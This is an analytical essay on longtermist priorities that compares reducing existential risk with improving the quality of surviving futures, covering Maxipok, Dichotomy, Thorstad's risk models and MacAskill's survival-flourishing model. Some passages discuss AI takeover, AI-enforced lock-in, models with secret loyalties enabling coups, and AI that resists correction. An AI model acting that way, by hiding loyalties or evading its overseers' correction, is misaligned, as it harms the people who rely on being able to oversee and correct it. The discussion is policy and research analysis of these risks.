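In their main example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. Let K_b be 1. The existential impact is then (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01, the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, and the total is −0.04. Maxipok still recommends the world government, because it counts only existential catastrophes and a 5% loss is much too small to be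 one.

With these figures, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. But the figures are stipulated, and an actual world government might also prevent other catastrophes, or it might become a dictatorship that destroyed most of the future's value, a harm that would count under Maxipok too. The example therefore proves that following Maxipok can lead to bad choices, but not how often the two kinds of impact conflict.

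Outside such conflicts, *Beyond Existential Risk* lists ways to have a trajectory impact without making extinction more likely. Governments could postpone lock-in by writing treaties on digital rights and space resources that expire unless renewed, or by temporarily banning territorial claims in space. They could also try to improve whatever becomes permanent, for instance by ensuring that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern advanced AI.

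MacAskill and Assadi state Maxipok more exactly so that they can test it as a general principle. In their version, when a decision is among those that matter most for the long-run future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, if an action counts as near-best when it achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact, it must also achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. This could hold if Dichotomy were true. Stated precisely, Dichotomy is the claim that possible futures cluster in two narrow ranges of value, one near zero and one very high, with little probability between them, and that no action can move a future outside those ranges.

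Getting from Dichotomy to Maxipok takes two further assumptions, which they regard as fairly innocuous. One is that people can meaningfully change the probability of ending up in the near-worthless cluster. The other is that differences in value within each cluster are very small compared with the gap between the two clusters. How small they need to be depends on how much anyone can reduce existential risk. If a large programme could reduce it by at most a tenth of a percentage point, then making good futures just 0.1% better would be worth about as much. In that case, Maxipok would follow only if the futures in the high-value cluster were almost equal in value.

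### Defences of Dichotomy

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve something like 90%.

If people become wealthy enough, even a weak wish to do good could lead them to devote most of the universe's resources to moral aims. Suppose a person's satisfaction is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral aims. Each extra unit of x adds less satisfaction than the last, while each unit of y adds the same amount. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. If f is the natural logarithm of x and g is only 0.001 × y, this rather selfish person spends the first 1,000 units of wealth on themselves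 and every later unit on moral aims. With a million units, 99.9% goes to moral aims.

But this does not determine what people think is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of people spending their surplus on endless temples to their favourite god. Selfish wants can also grow without limit across a population even if each person's wants do not, since everyone may want to be the richest person alive. If one immortal dictator held all the power, the future could be anything from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. The earlier doubts about moral convergence also apply here, because this defence needs nearly every surviving civilisation to be drawn towards the same outcome, and wealth alone gives little reason to expect that.

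Dichotomy could also be true if value has a ceiling. A bounded form of total utilitarianism gives a world the value V = f(Σvᵢ), where vᵢ is the wellbeing of each individual and f keeps rising but never passes a limit. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which has a limit of 1. If common-sense utopia contains 2 units of wellbeing, its value is tanh(2), or about 0.96, and a larger civilisation could add at most about 0.04. Most futures in which humanity flourishes at all would then be close to the maximum value.

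This supports Maxipok only if the ceiling is low enough for ordinary success to approach it, but high enough that today's world does not. If today's world were already near the ceiling, there would be little left to gain by surviving. MacAskill and Assadi also object that a ceiling on total value makes the right choice today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, which they find absurd.

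They find a limit on how bad a future can be even less plausible than a limit on how good it can be. They imagine that the whole solar system is about to support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain for very long lives. A technology could painlessly end civilisation first, but if it fails, there will be ten times as many victims. They think it at least fairly plausible that a decision-maker should use it only if the chance of failure is below one in ten, which implies that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad. If so, there is no limit to how bad a future can be, and making a terrible future somewhat less terrible can be among the best things anyone can do. The values of possible futures would then form one cluster at the top and a long tail below zero. Many people will share that intuition about suffering, and for them this defence fails.

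The remaining defence doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. Suppose there is some best use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", such as whatever computer hardware produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is far better than everything else, a civilisation that doesn't make it achieves almost nothing compared with one that does. They treat this condition as met if likely positive uses of resources, other than the near-best, are on average less than a thousandth as valuable as the near-best.

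The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless is a bad reason to accept this, because people do not arrange matter at random, as with the aircraft mentioned earlier. The relevant comparison is between the best uses of matter and the uses that future people are likely to choose. Some evidence suggests that this gap could be large. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and respondents to the survey mentioned earlier rated their most intense experiences well above their next most intense. On the other hand, perceived light, sound and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

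MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between ten years that are continuously as good as the best moments of one's life so far, and three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option judges the best possible experience to be less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. But we may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Evolution gave animals a greater capacity for agony than for joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in minutes but can never gain as much so quickly. Beings designed from scratch might have much higher peaks. On theories that value beauty or satisfied desires, it is unclear how to make the comparison. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right for a claim that rests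 on a few memoirs, a survey and analogies with eyesight.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that make valorium hold 30% of the resources and the rest produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. That share could be any percentage, and individuals could also split their own budgets between valorium and other things. An extreme gap in value between good and ordinary uses of resources makes the value of the future almost proportional to the share that goes to good uses, rather than forcing futures into two clusters. People could increase that share a little, without preventing any existential catastrophe, by giving better moral views more influence before space settlement begins.

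When MacAskill and Assadi summarised *Against Maxipok* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that dividing the universe could just as well support Dichotomy. On this view, if a vast number of groups divide the universe, good and bad territories average out, so most futures have a similar total value and the main priority is to avoid extinction before the division. The arithmetic supports the averaging part of this argument. If each of 10,000 equal and independent territories has a 10% chance of being used well, the share used well will nearly always be between 9% and 11%.

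But the average could still shift, even though futures cluster around it. If something raised each territory's chance from 10% to 11%, the expected value of the whole future would rise by a tenth. The territories would not be independent, because all the settlers would come from the same few cultures at about the same time, so a change in those cultures could affect every territory at once. The reader thought the average would be hard to influence. That is a fair doubt about what people can do, but divided resources would still leave most futures far from both the worst and the best.

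Uncertainty is the other general argument against Dichotomy. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two theories. On one, the future's value is always below 0.1 or above 0.9. On the other, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Overall, this person should assign a 40% chance to a value between 0.1 and 0.9. A defender of Dichotomy can reply that it should still guide decisions, because the stakes may be higher if it is true. If valorium would make the best futures a thousand times more valuable, the possibility that it exists might dominate the decisions even of someone who doubts it.

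*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Someone who takes seriously a use of resources a thousand times better than ordinary ones should also consider one that is a hundred thousand times better, since it seems unreasonable to think the second a hundred times less likely. The same holds for one ten billion times better. The expected value then grows without end, as in the St Petersburg game, where a prize that doubles with each coin toss has an infinite average payout. This is a good reason to distrust the defender's way of comparing theories, though no rival method has general support. Uncertainty also doesn't show that anyone can move the future through the middle range, only that we should not rule that range out.

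### Maxipok as a working rule

Another reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that a rule of thumb is neither true nor false, and that we should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules the same people might realistically follow. By this standard, one case in which Maxipok recommends the wrong world government proves little. The reader also rejected a stronger principle, that nearly all impartial altruists should let Maxipok guide them. The reader granted that Bostrom had in some ways written in support of this principle, but doubted that he would have accepted the exact version that MacAskill and Assadi attack. Finally, the reader complained that showing that better actions exist doesn't tell people how to find them.

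MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists look instead for "grand challenges", events for which the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. This category also covers space governance and the rights of digital minds, but estimates of whether an event meets the 0.1% threshold will be at least as uncertain as estimates of existential risk.

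The same reader offered a weaker and more plausible form of Dichotomy, in which most harmful lock-ins might leave the future with less than 10% of the value it would have had without any lock-in. These lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so someone following Maxipok would already have reason to prevent them. If value is a product of many factors, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, a single bad law about digital minds could do this much damage. Much of the practical disagreement would then disappear, because both sides would work on the same laws and institutions and only classify the work differently.

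How far it disappears depends on the baseline. Greaves measures a catastrophe against the future's current expected value. MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5% to 10% of its possible value on average. A lock-in at 8% of the best would then be about what we should expect anyway, so it would not be a catastrophe in her sense, even though it would rule out everything better. The reader's proposal works only if we compare lock-in with an open future that would probably have gone much better.

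A third reader thought that Maxipok's main advantage was political. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. This is a strong reason for diplomats to begin with preventing extinction. It is a weaker argument against postponing lock-in, since disagreement about what should replace a treaty can itself lead rivals to agree that it should expire after twenty years.

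### Whether other effects last

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still defend an exclusive focus on extinction. They could argue that extinction is permanent, whereas all other effects of what we do now will fade over millions of years, because empires and creeds don't last.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. Another species might replace humans on Earth, and he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space at around 50%. If the new species and the aliens each have an independent 50% chance of settling the region, there is a one-in-four chance that it stays empty. If whoever settles it would also create as much value as humans would have, preventing human extinction is worth 75% less than it appears. These figures are guesses, but rejecting the conclusion because humans would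 do better than their replacements also requires predicting the quality of civilisations in the distant future.

The same difficulty arises with AI takeover, which would normally leave an AI civilisation behind. Anyone who thinks takeover is bad for the long run must believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason for someone to trust that judgement but refuse to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. Wash-out would therefore not support Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi point out that wash-out supports the narrower rule of maximising the chance that civilisation survives in some form, and that people following this rule would have no reason to work on AI alignment.

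To show that other effects can last as long as extinction, Forethought needs events that could have gone either way, that predictably make the future better or worse, and that have effects lasting for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. History has few clear examples. MacAskill compares history to a spinning roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. Rulers have always died, failed to pass on their exact values and lost control of their institutions, which has limited how long their influence lasts. Advanced technology could remove all three limits.

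*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests how a government that dominated the world could make its constitution last. The government could train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, build every military and police robot to obey it, and store copies of the AI in many places. As the working AIs learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same aims and to consult it about what the constitution was intended to mean.

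Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People will be able to choose the values of the digital minds they create, and perhaps those of their own children, so a dictator might not need secret police because nobody would want to rebel. Even without a dictator, a generation that could design its successors might make its own moral mistakes permanent. People might do the same to themselves. A zealot, for example, might make himself unable to doubt his faith.

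Regimes have also fallen to rivals and to surprises such as new inventions. But inventions would become rarer as a civilisation discovered most of what there is to discover, and a single world power would have no rivals. If many groups settled space instead, the distances between stars might make a star system so hard to conquer that its first owners could keep it for ever. Settlement could start soon after advanced AI arrives, since minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to launch probes towards every star in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy.

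A regime need not have all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to become secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. If each step has a 90% chance of success, ten steps would cover about 10,000 years, but the regime would have only about a 35% chance of completing them all. For a regime to last indefinitely, the chance of failure at each step has to keep shrinking.

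A reader of *Against Maxipok* raised another doubt, about the AI that enforces the constitution. It would still have to learn about the world, and new evidence might change how it pursued its aims or even how it interpreted the constitution. If it sometimes acted at random, as rational agents may have reason to do, society might eventually escape its control by chance. Reloading the original AI is a partial answer, but it might not know how to apply the constitution to circumstances it had never imagined, just as a copy of Madison might not know how to apply his ideas today.

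MacAskill estimates, as a matter of judgement, that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty (strictly, the variance) in how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction and AI takeover. The case that something will become permanent is stronger than the case that anyone can tell which interventions will make it better. For example, he thinks the framers of the US Constitution may turn out to have steered the very distant future by writing liberal values into law, but they could not have known that AI would one day enforce those values.

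### Constant risk and the time of perils

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) challenges the priority of existential risk while accepting expected value and the moral importance of future people. It argues that work on existential risk may still be worth far less than its supporters suppose, and that high estimates of the risk weaken the case for that work further.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is

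V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the entire future is worth only four times as much as one century. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand times as much as one century.

If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the probability of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century's value and the chance of later centuries, which together are worth v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century's value, the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk, but the future that survival makes possible is shorter in expectation. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would gain only v.

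The more pessimistic we are about risk, the less a cut of one percentage point is worth. Going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. *High risk, low reward* also covers cases where later centuries are more valuable than this one, and where an action reduces the risk in every century. The table gives the gain from cutting risk by a tenth.

| Assumption | Gain if risk is 20% per century | Gain if risk is 0.2% per century |
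|---|---|---|
| Constant value, risk falls this century only | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value grows in proportion to time, risk falls this century only | 0.5v | 50v |
| Value grows with the square of time, risk falls this century only | 4.5v | about 50,000v |
| Constant value, risk falls in every century | about 0.56v | about 56v |

These models produce very large numbers only when the assumed risk is low. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. With 20% risk per century, the expected number of future lives falls to four billion. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity would need to bring the risk below about two in a million per century. Bostrom's seemingly small change of a millionth of a percentage point would therefore require cutting the risk in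 each century from 20% by a factor of about 100,000.

The correction can affect practical choices. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimate that a $250 billion programme that reduces biological risk by 1% would cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved, on the assumptions most favourable to it. When Thorstad reworks the estimate, the cost rises to about $50 if other dangers bring the total risk to 20% per century, and to $250 if the programme reduces biological risk only in this century. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health charities is around $100.

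He adds that future populations may be much smaller than longtermists assume. Demographers expect world population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. But this projection covers only biological humans, and Bostrom's largest figures come from digital minds, whose numbers would not depend on how many children people want.

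High background risk reduces the value of permanently improving the quality of the future. Under Thorstad's simplest model, a permanent 5% improvement in every century is worth 5% of V, which is 0.2v if the risk is 20% per century and about 50v if it is 0.1%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v in both cases. This comparison favours the improvement, because the improvement is assumed to last for ever and the cut in risk only a century. But it does show that constant risk doesn't support Maxipok, even if the future is likely to be short.

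The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, new technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself before it has learned to control that power, and risk will fall to a very low level if we survive this period. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% per century after that. Surviving this century is then worth about 8,000v, so reducing its risk from 20% to 18% gains about 160v, compared with 0.1v under constant risk. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the gain falls to about 27v, because humanity will probably not survive the other nine. The reply therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad agrees that the hypothesis is the best way to reconcile high current risk with the claim that reducing it is enormously valuable, but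 he does not think it has good support.

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines the version of the hypothesis common among people who work on AI risk. For this version to hold, existential risk must be high now, and people must be able to reduce it. Aligned AI must then cut risk from every source and keep it low for a very long time. The future that follows must be vast and good, and the correct morality must make bringing it about overwhelmingly important. Bernard breaks this into 18 premises, any of which could be false. For instance, aligned AI might make people richer without making them safer, or help them invent new weapons faster than they could defend against them.

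Bernard gives the whole story a low credence but does not put numbers on the premises. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the combined chance would be about 15%. At 80% each, it would be under 2%. These calculations understate the story's likelihood, because Bernard does not claim that every premise is necessary, and many are probably positively correlated.

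Even a low credence that the danger will be brief may be enough. With the figures used above, a 1% chance that it lasts for only two centuries contributes 1.6v, sixteen times the gain under constant risk. Acting on this reasoning means basing the decision on an improbable scenario. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the probabilities need not be tiny. It cites Nick Beckstead's view that, with so much uncertainty, it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. That seems reasonable, but it does not establish how much anyone can change the chance of survival.

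The time of perils hypothesis also makes an exclusive focus on existential risk harder to defend. For risk to fall almost to zero and stay there, some institution or technology has to keep the world stable for millions of years. In the version Bernard examines, that technology is aligned AI. An AI that could prevent every future war and pandemic could probably also enforce a constitution, a division of the stars or a rule about who counts as a person. Anyone who expects it to keep humanity safe for that long has little reason to think the effects of these other choices would fade.

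## Comparing work on survival with work on the quality of the future

If some effects of this century's choices will last, a donor can help the long-run future by making survival more likely or by making the future better if we survive. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, the reposted text of *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, which he wrote with Phil Trammell, compares the two with a simple model:

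expected value of the future ≈ S × F

Surviving (S) is the probability that no event by 2100 locks in a near-worthless future. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if no such event occurs, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

The model starts from expected value, which is the chance that we survive (S) multiplied by the value of the future if we do (F), plus the chance that we don't multiplied by the value of the future in that case. The second product is almost zero, because a near-worthless future counts as a failure to survive. A takeover by an AI that fills space with worthless things therefore lowers S, while a takeover by an AI whose civilisation achieved a tenth of the possible value would lower F. MacAskill concedes that this division can be unintuitive, but he could not find a better one.

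A long future also requires surviving the centuries after this one. MacAskill assumes nothing we do now changes the chance of surviving them. A 50% chance, for example, would halve the value of every option without changing their ranking, so he drops it from the formula. He admits the assumption isn't strictly true, but he thinks work on later survival would look more like work on F than work on S.

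He also assumes that F is positive. If the average surviving future were worse than extinction, raising S would do harm. Suffering risks count under F in this model, so many people with suffering-focused views would reject the assumption.

### What a point of S or F is worth

MacAskill illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, which gives an expected value of 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point increases that to 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point instead increases it to 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008, or eight times as much. The gain from F is larger because it applies in the 80% of cases in which we survive, while an extra point of S adds only a 1% chance of a future worth 10% of the best.

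He prefers to compare equal proportional cuts in the shortfall in each factor. The risk of not surviving is 20%, so a 1% cut in it adds 0.002 to S and 0.0002 to expected value. The shortfall in flourishing is 90%, so a 1% cut in it adds 0.009 to F and 0.0072 to expected value, which is 36 times as much. In general, the ratio of the second gain to the first is S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)]. The table also includes two cases in which the cut in the risk of not surviving adds more expected value.

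| S | F | Gain from 1 point more S | Gain from 1 point more F | Ratio | Gain from 1% cut in (1 − S) | Gain from 1% cut in (1 − F) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0065 | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |
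| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.9 | 0.0018 | 0.0008 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.0032 | 0.0012 | 0.4 |

(The supplement misprints the last two gains in the 0.99 row as 0.0001 and 0.9801, though its ratio is right.)

Both ratios are above 1 whenever S is larger than F. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* acknowledges that the argument fails for anyone with a very high "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe from AI. The threshold depends on F. If F is 10%, p(doom) would have to be above 90%. Someone who expects survivors to achieve 90% of the best should put survival first, on scale alone, at any risk above 10%. Some people hold a view like this because they think an AI aligned with what people would want on reflection would secure most of the possible value almost automatically.

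All these inputs are guesses. For the risk to survival, Forethought cites about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 16% from the philosopher Toby Ord. The first two figures cover only extinction, while Ord's covers all existential risk this century, so his is the closest match to 1 − S. With F at 10%, it gives a proportional ratio of 47. The estimate of F matters at least as much, and nobody has a record of forecasting anything like it. With S at 80%, raising F from 10% to 50% lowers the ratio from 36 to 4. MacAskill judges the difference in scale to be about 100, within a range of 1.9 to 9,801.

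The proportional comparison also assumes that people could close the whole gap between us and the best feasible future. If politics or human nature kept F from ever rising above 30%, only 20 points would be open to improvement instead of 90. The quality of the future would still be the larger problem, but the ratio would fall from 36 to 8.

### When survival depended on our help

A world that needs rescuing is probably badly run in other ways too, which reduces the value of rescuing it. MacAskill imagines that we are equally likely to be in a well-run world, where F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%, or a badly run one, where F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%.

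Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we had not prevented it. The probability that we are in the badly run world rises from 50% to

0.38 × 0.5 / (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.95

Expected F is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. The survival we gained is worth about a fifth of what it seemed, and a point of F becomes about 42 times as valuable as a point of S, rather than eight times.

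The result depends on how the programme lowers the risk. A programme that prevents one in 20 catastrophes in each world lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points in the badly run world and by only 0.1 in the well-run one, so nearly all the extra survival is in the world with the poor future. The discount would disappear if a programme lowered the risk by a full point in both worlds, but that would require preventing half of all catastrophes in the well-run world, which is much harder to believe.

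MacAskill sees no strong reason to apply a similar discount to raising F. He adds that if existential risk is high this year, it is probably high in later years too, so a civilisation we rescue once may soon need rescuing again. On some moral views, the expected value of a world that needed rescuing could be negative, because threats and other sources of vast suffering may be more common there.

He also gives a reason to expect the opposite. If very efficient AI algorithms are possible, AI may become dangerous sooner, but each computation could also produce more value. Survival would then be most valuable in the worlds with the highest takeover risk. He finds this weaker than the argument for the discount but calls the matter debatable. Both arguments rely on correlations that nobody has measured.

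### Neglectedness and tractability

To judge what a donation would achieve, MacAskill considers a problem's size, its neglectedness (how little money and labour already go to it) and its tractability (how much progress a given percentage increase in that money and labour would bring). He guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival.

His main reason is that people don't want to die. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, a figure based on what people pay to avoid small risks. At that rate, removing a 0.1% chance that everyone in the United States dies would be worth more than $1 trillion. Nobody expects the government to spend that much, but warning signs could turn some of this latent demand into funding. Far fewer people care whether distant galaxies are put to good use. Critics replied that officials devised the $10 million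 figure for small trade-offs, and that it can't be used to estimate what a society would pay to avoid its own destruction. But the difference in how many people care about each goal doesn't depend on that figure.

Flourishing as a whole is less clearly neglected. Most political movements want a better future, and many people already work against autocracy. The neglected part is the effect of advanced AI, including the possibility that a few people could use it to stage a coup.

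MacAskill thinks that if his case fails, it probably fails on tractability. Neglect is partly a bad sign, since it may be easier to alert people to a danger they already fear than to interest them in something new. Some people will actively resist, such as those who profit from owning AI systems and so have a reason to deny those systems rights. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic but can't decide who owns space. Some of the problems may also arise only late in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development and capabilities rise very fast. By then, far more capable AI systems could work on them, and early human work may be irrelevant.

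On the other side, work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics looked hopeless a decade ago, and dozens of organisations now do it. MacAskill says he was sceptical and was wrong. This is good evidence that a small field can learn to use money and talent. It does not show that the work has lowered the risk of takeover, and we can learn little from one success about the fields that failed to grow.

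He also argues that tractability varies less than the other two factors. Suppose that doubling the resources for an ordinary problem solves 10% of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. He thinks few serious problems are much less tractable than that. Yet he guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival. If survival is an ordinary problem, the pessimistic end of that guess means that solving 10% of flourishing takes 100 doublings, which would require more money than exists.

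MacAskill says that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. If his factor of 100 for scale were reliable, work on flourishing would be about 100 times as valuable as work on survival, or between 10 and 1,000 times at the ends of his ranges. He concludes only that it is at least comparable in value to work on survival. His caution is sensible, because with the lowest figure for scale in his tables and the least favourable guesses for the rest, work on survival would be about five times as valuable.

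He expects personal fit to decide the matter for many individuals. He advises many people drawn to work on flourishing to build skills or savings until the field has more openings. That advice is better suited to people who expect general AI to take a decade than to those who expect it within three years.

### Proposals for a better future

The case for working on flourishing therefore depends on what people can do to promote it. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) lists proposals that he has not examined in depth, and he expects many of them to turn out misguided or even harmful.

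Safeguards against AI-enabled coups are the furthest along. AI could enable a coup if it is loyal to one leader instead of an institution, whether openly or secretly, or if only a small group has access to powerful systems for strategy or cyberwarfare. Developers could train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, test them for hidden loyalties, and restrict what even senior executives can do with them. Armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers. Companies and defence ministries can start on all of this with present systems, and can see its value without a theory of the ideal future.

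Developers can also work now on the values they give their models. Forethought distinguishes value alignment, where an AI wants to do good, from corrigibility and from control, where it cannot do harm even if it tries. Good values would matter if humans stay in charge, because an AI adviser could object to a selfish plan as a decent friend would. They would also matter if humans lose control, since an AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth. MacAskill would like AI to be morally uncertain and to keep improving its views, because an AI may correct a flawed way of reasoning but tends to preserve a flawed set of values. He doubts that companies will build such an AI. They want predictable models that avoid controversy, and an AI with its own idea of the good may be harder to correct.

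Better tools for thinking are also achievable. An independent agency could rate models on whether they help users form true beliefs. Donors could pay for AI models to research the largest strategic questions as soon as the models do it well enough, which would let donors quickly spend a lot of money just before general AI arrives. Privacy rules and procurement procedures may slow governments' use of these tools, so helping officials adopt them could be as useful as building them.

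Space law and the rights of digital minds are at an earlier stage. A new space treaty could bar anyone from claiming resources outside the solar system without international agreement. Such a clause would be easy to propose and might meet little opposition while officials think the matter remote, but it is doubtful that it would restrain a country that already had superintelligence. On digital minds, AI companies can hire people to work on AI welfare, as Anthropic has done. Forethought also wants early discussion of whether AI systems should own property or vote, but admits it has no good answers.

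Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a precedent for treaties that expire unless renewed. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

The most ambitious proposals would slow the intelligence explosion or put the development of superintelligence under an international project. The United States and China might each limit the number of chips or power stations they build in a year, as long as the other did too. Both have a reason to agree, since a guaranteed 80% of a very large gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it. Only governments can make such deals, so a donor can do little beyond supporting research and advocacy. A single project could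 also give its leaders the kind of power that the coup safeguards are supposed to prevent.

One argument in the essay supports concentrating power. If the value of the future is a product of many factors, it is better for the factors to succeed or fail together. One decision-maker who might get everything right can therefore be worth more in expectation than many who will each get something wrong. But Forethought also warns of the dangers of seizing power from others and misjudging one's own virtue. The argument also relies on multiplying the factors, which is the weakest part of the product model.

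Voting reform shows that a good proposal can be well understood and still not be widely adopted. Researchers have known for decades about voting methods better than choosing one candidate from a list, but according to Forethought, no major institution has adopted them to a significant degree, because any change of method shifts power.

Preventing pandemics and wars that would kill billions but leave survivors is easier to fund, since organisations already do it. Forethought includes this work because such a disaster could destroy democracies and leave a less trusting and open-minded culture. The work also reduces the risk of extinction. The proposals that people can act on now tend to be close to AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, where other donors are already active, while the most neglected ones mostly need more research first. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the high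 estimate of neglectedness for questions such as space ownership by a tractability estimate based on the encouraging evidence for coup safeguards, since these are different kinds of work.

### The debate week of March 2025

In the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), users voted on whether, on the margin, reducing the chance of "our" extinction is better than increasing the value of futures in which we survive. The scale ran from full disagreement to full agreement, and the users who explained their votes included some at each end. The organisers' summary, *Best of*, published the final result as an image, without an average or a count.

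Much of the disagreement was about the word "our", which the organisers defined as all intelligent life that began on Earth. An AI civilisation with valuable lives would therefore count as survival even if it had killed every human. On that definition, several voters put the chance of extinction this century at around 1% or less. Moorhouse voted 64% against the statement partly for this reason. Another participant thought AI risk deserved the most attention but voted 86% against, because he classed nearly all of that risk under the value of futures in which we survive. A supporter of a ban on advanced AI found the definition so far from ordinary usage that he ignored it and voted fairly strongly in favour.

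An organiser added that a takeover by an AI without consciousness or moral value should count as extinction if humans died out. That brings the definition closer to the S and F model, but people must then decide what is valuable before they can say what counts as extinction. The definition also excludes takeovers in which such an AI keeps humans alive, even though these lower S in MacAskill's model. Two people could agree on every fact about AI takeover and want to fund the same research, yet vote on opposite sides.

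The forum member jackva thought the debate had little practical use, because few interventions predictably help one aim and not the other, and that discussing it in public might alienate possible allies. A contributor to the EA Forum debate noticed that people kept asking what anyone could do to improve the future besides ensuring survival.

David Manheim made this doubt his main objection in the EA Forum post *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* When he voted, he wrote that there might be something meaningful to discuss if people had any tractable way to affect future AI systems. Others suggested influencing those systems' values or asking them to work out which goals to pursue. An organiser who shared Manheim's doubt replied that we understand present models too poorly to know their goals, and that he knew of no uncontroversial value to give them beyond what is needed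 to control them. MacAskill answered the general worry about tractability by pointing again to the early years of AI safety.

Manheim's doubt also applies to much of the work on survival. If nobody can influence how future AI systems behave, alignment research cannot prevent a takeover either. But the doubt does not apply to stopping or delaying the development of such systems, which would reduce the risk without control over what they value. It also does not apply to rules about how humans use AI. For example, a requirement that two branches of government approve a military system could work even if the system's values remained unknown.

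Another participant argued that extinction is permanent while changes in values and institutions tend to fade. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction (the end of all Earth-originating intelligence). The participant's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much and said the answer depended on what counts as lock-in.

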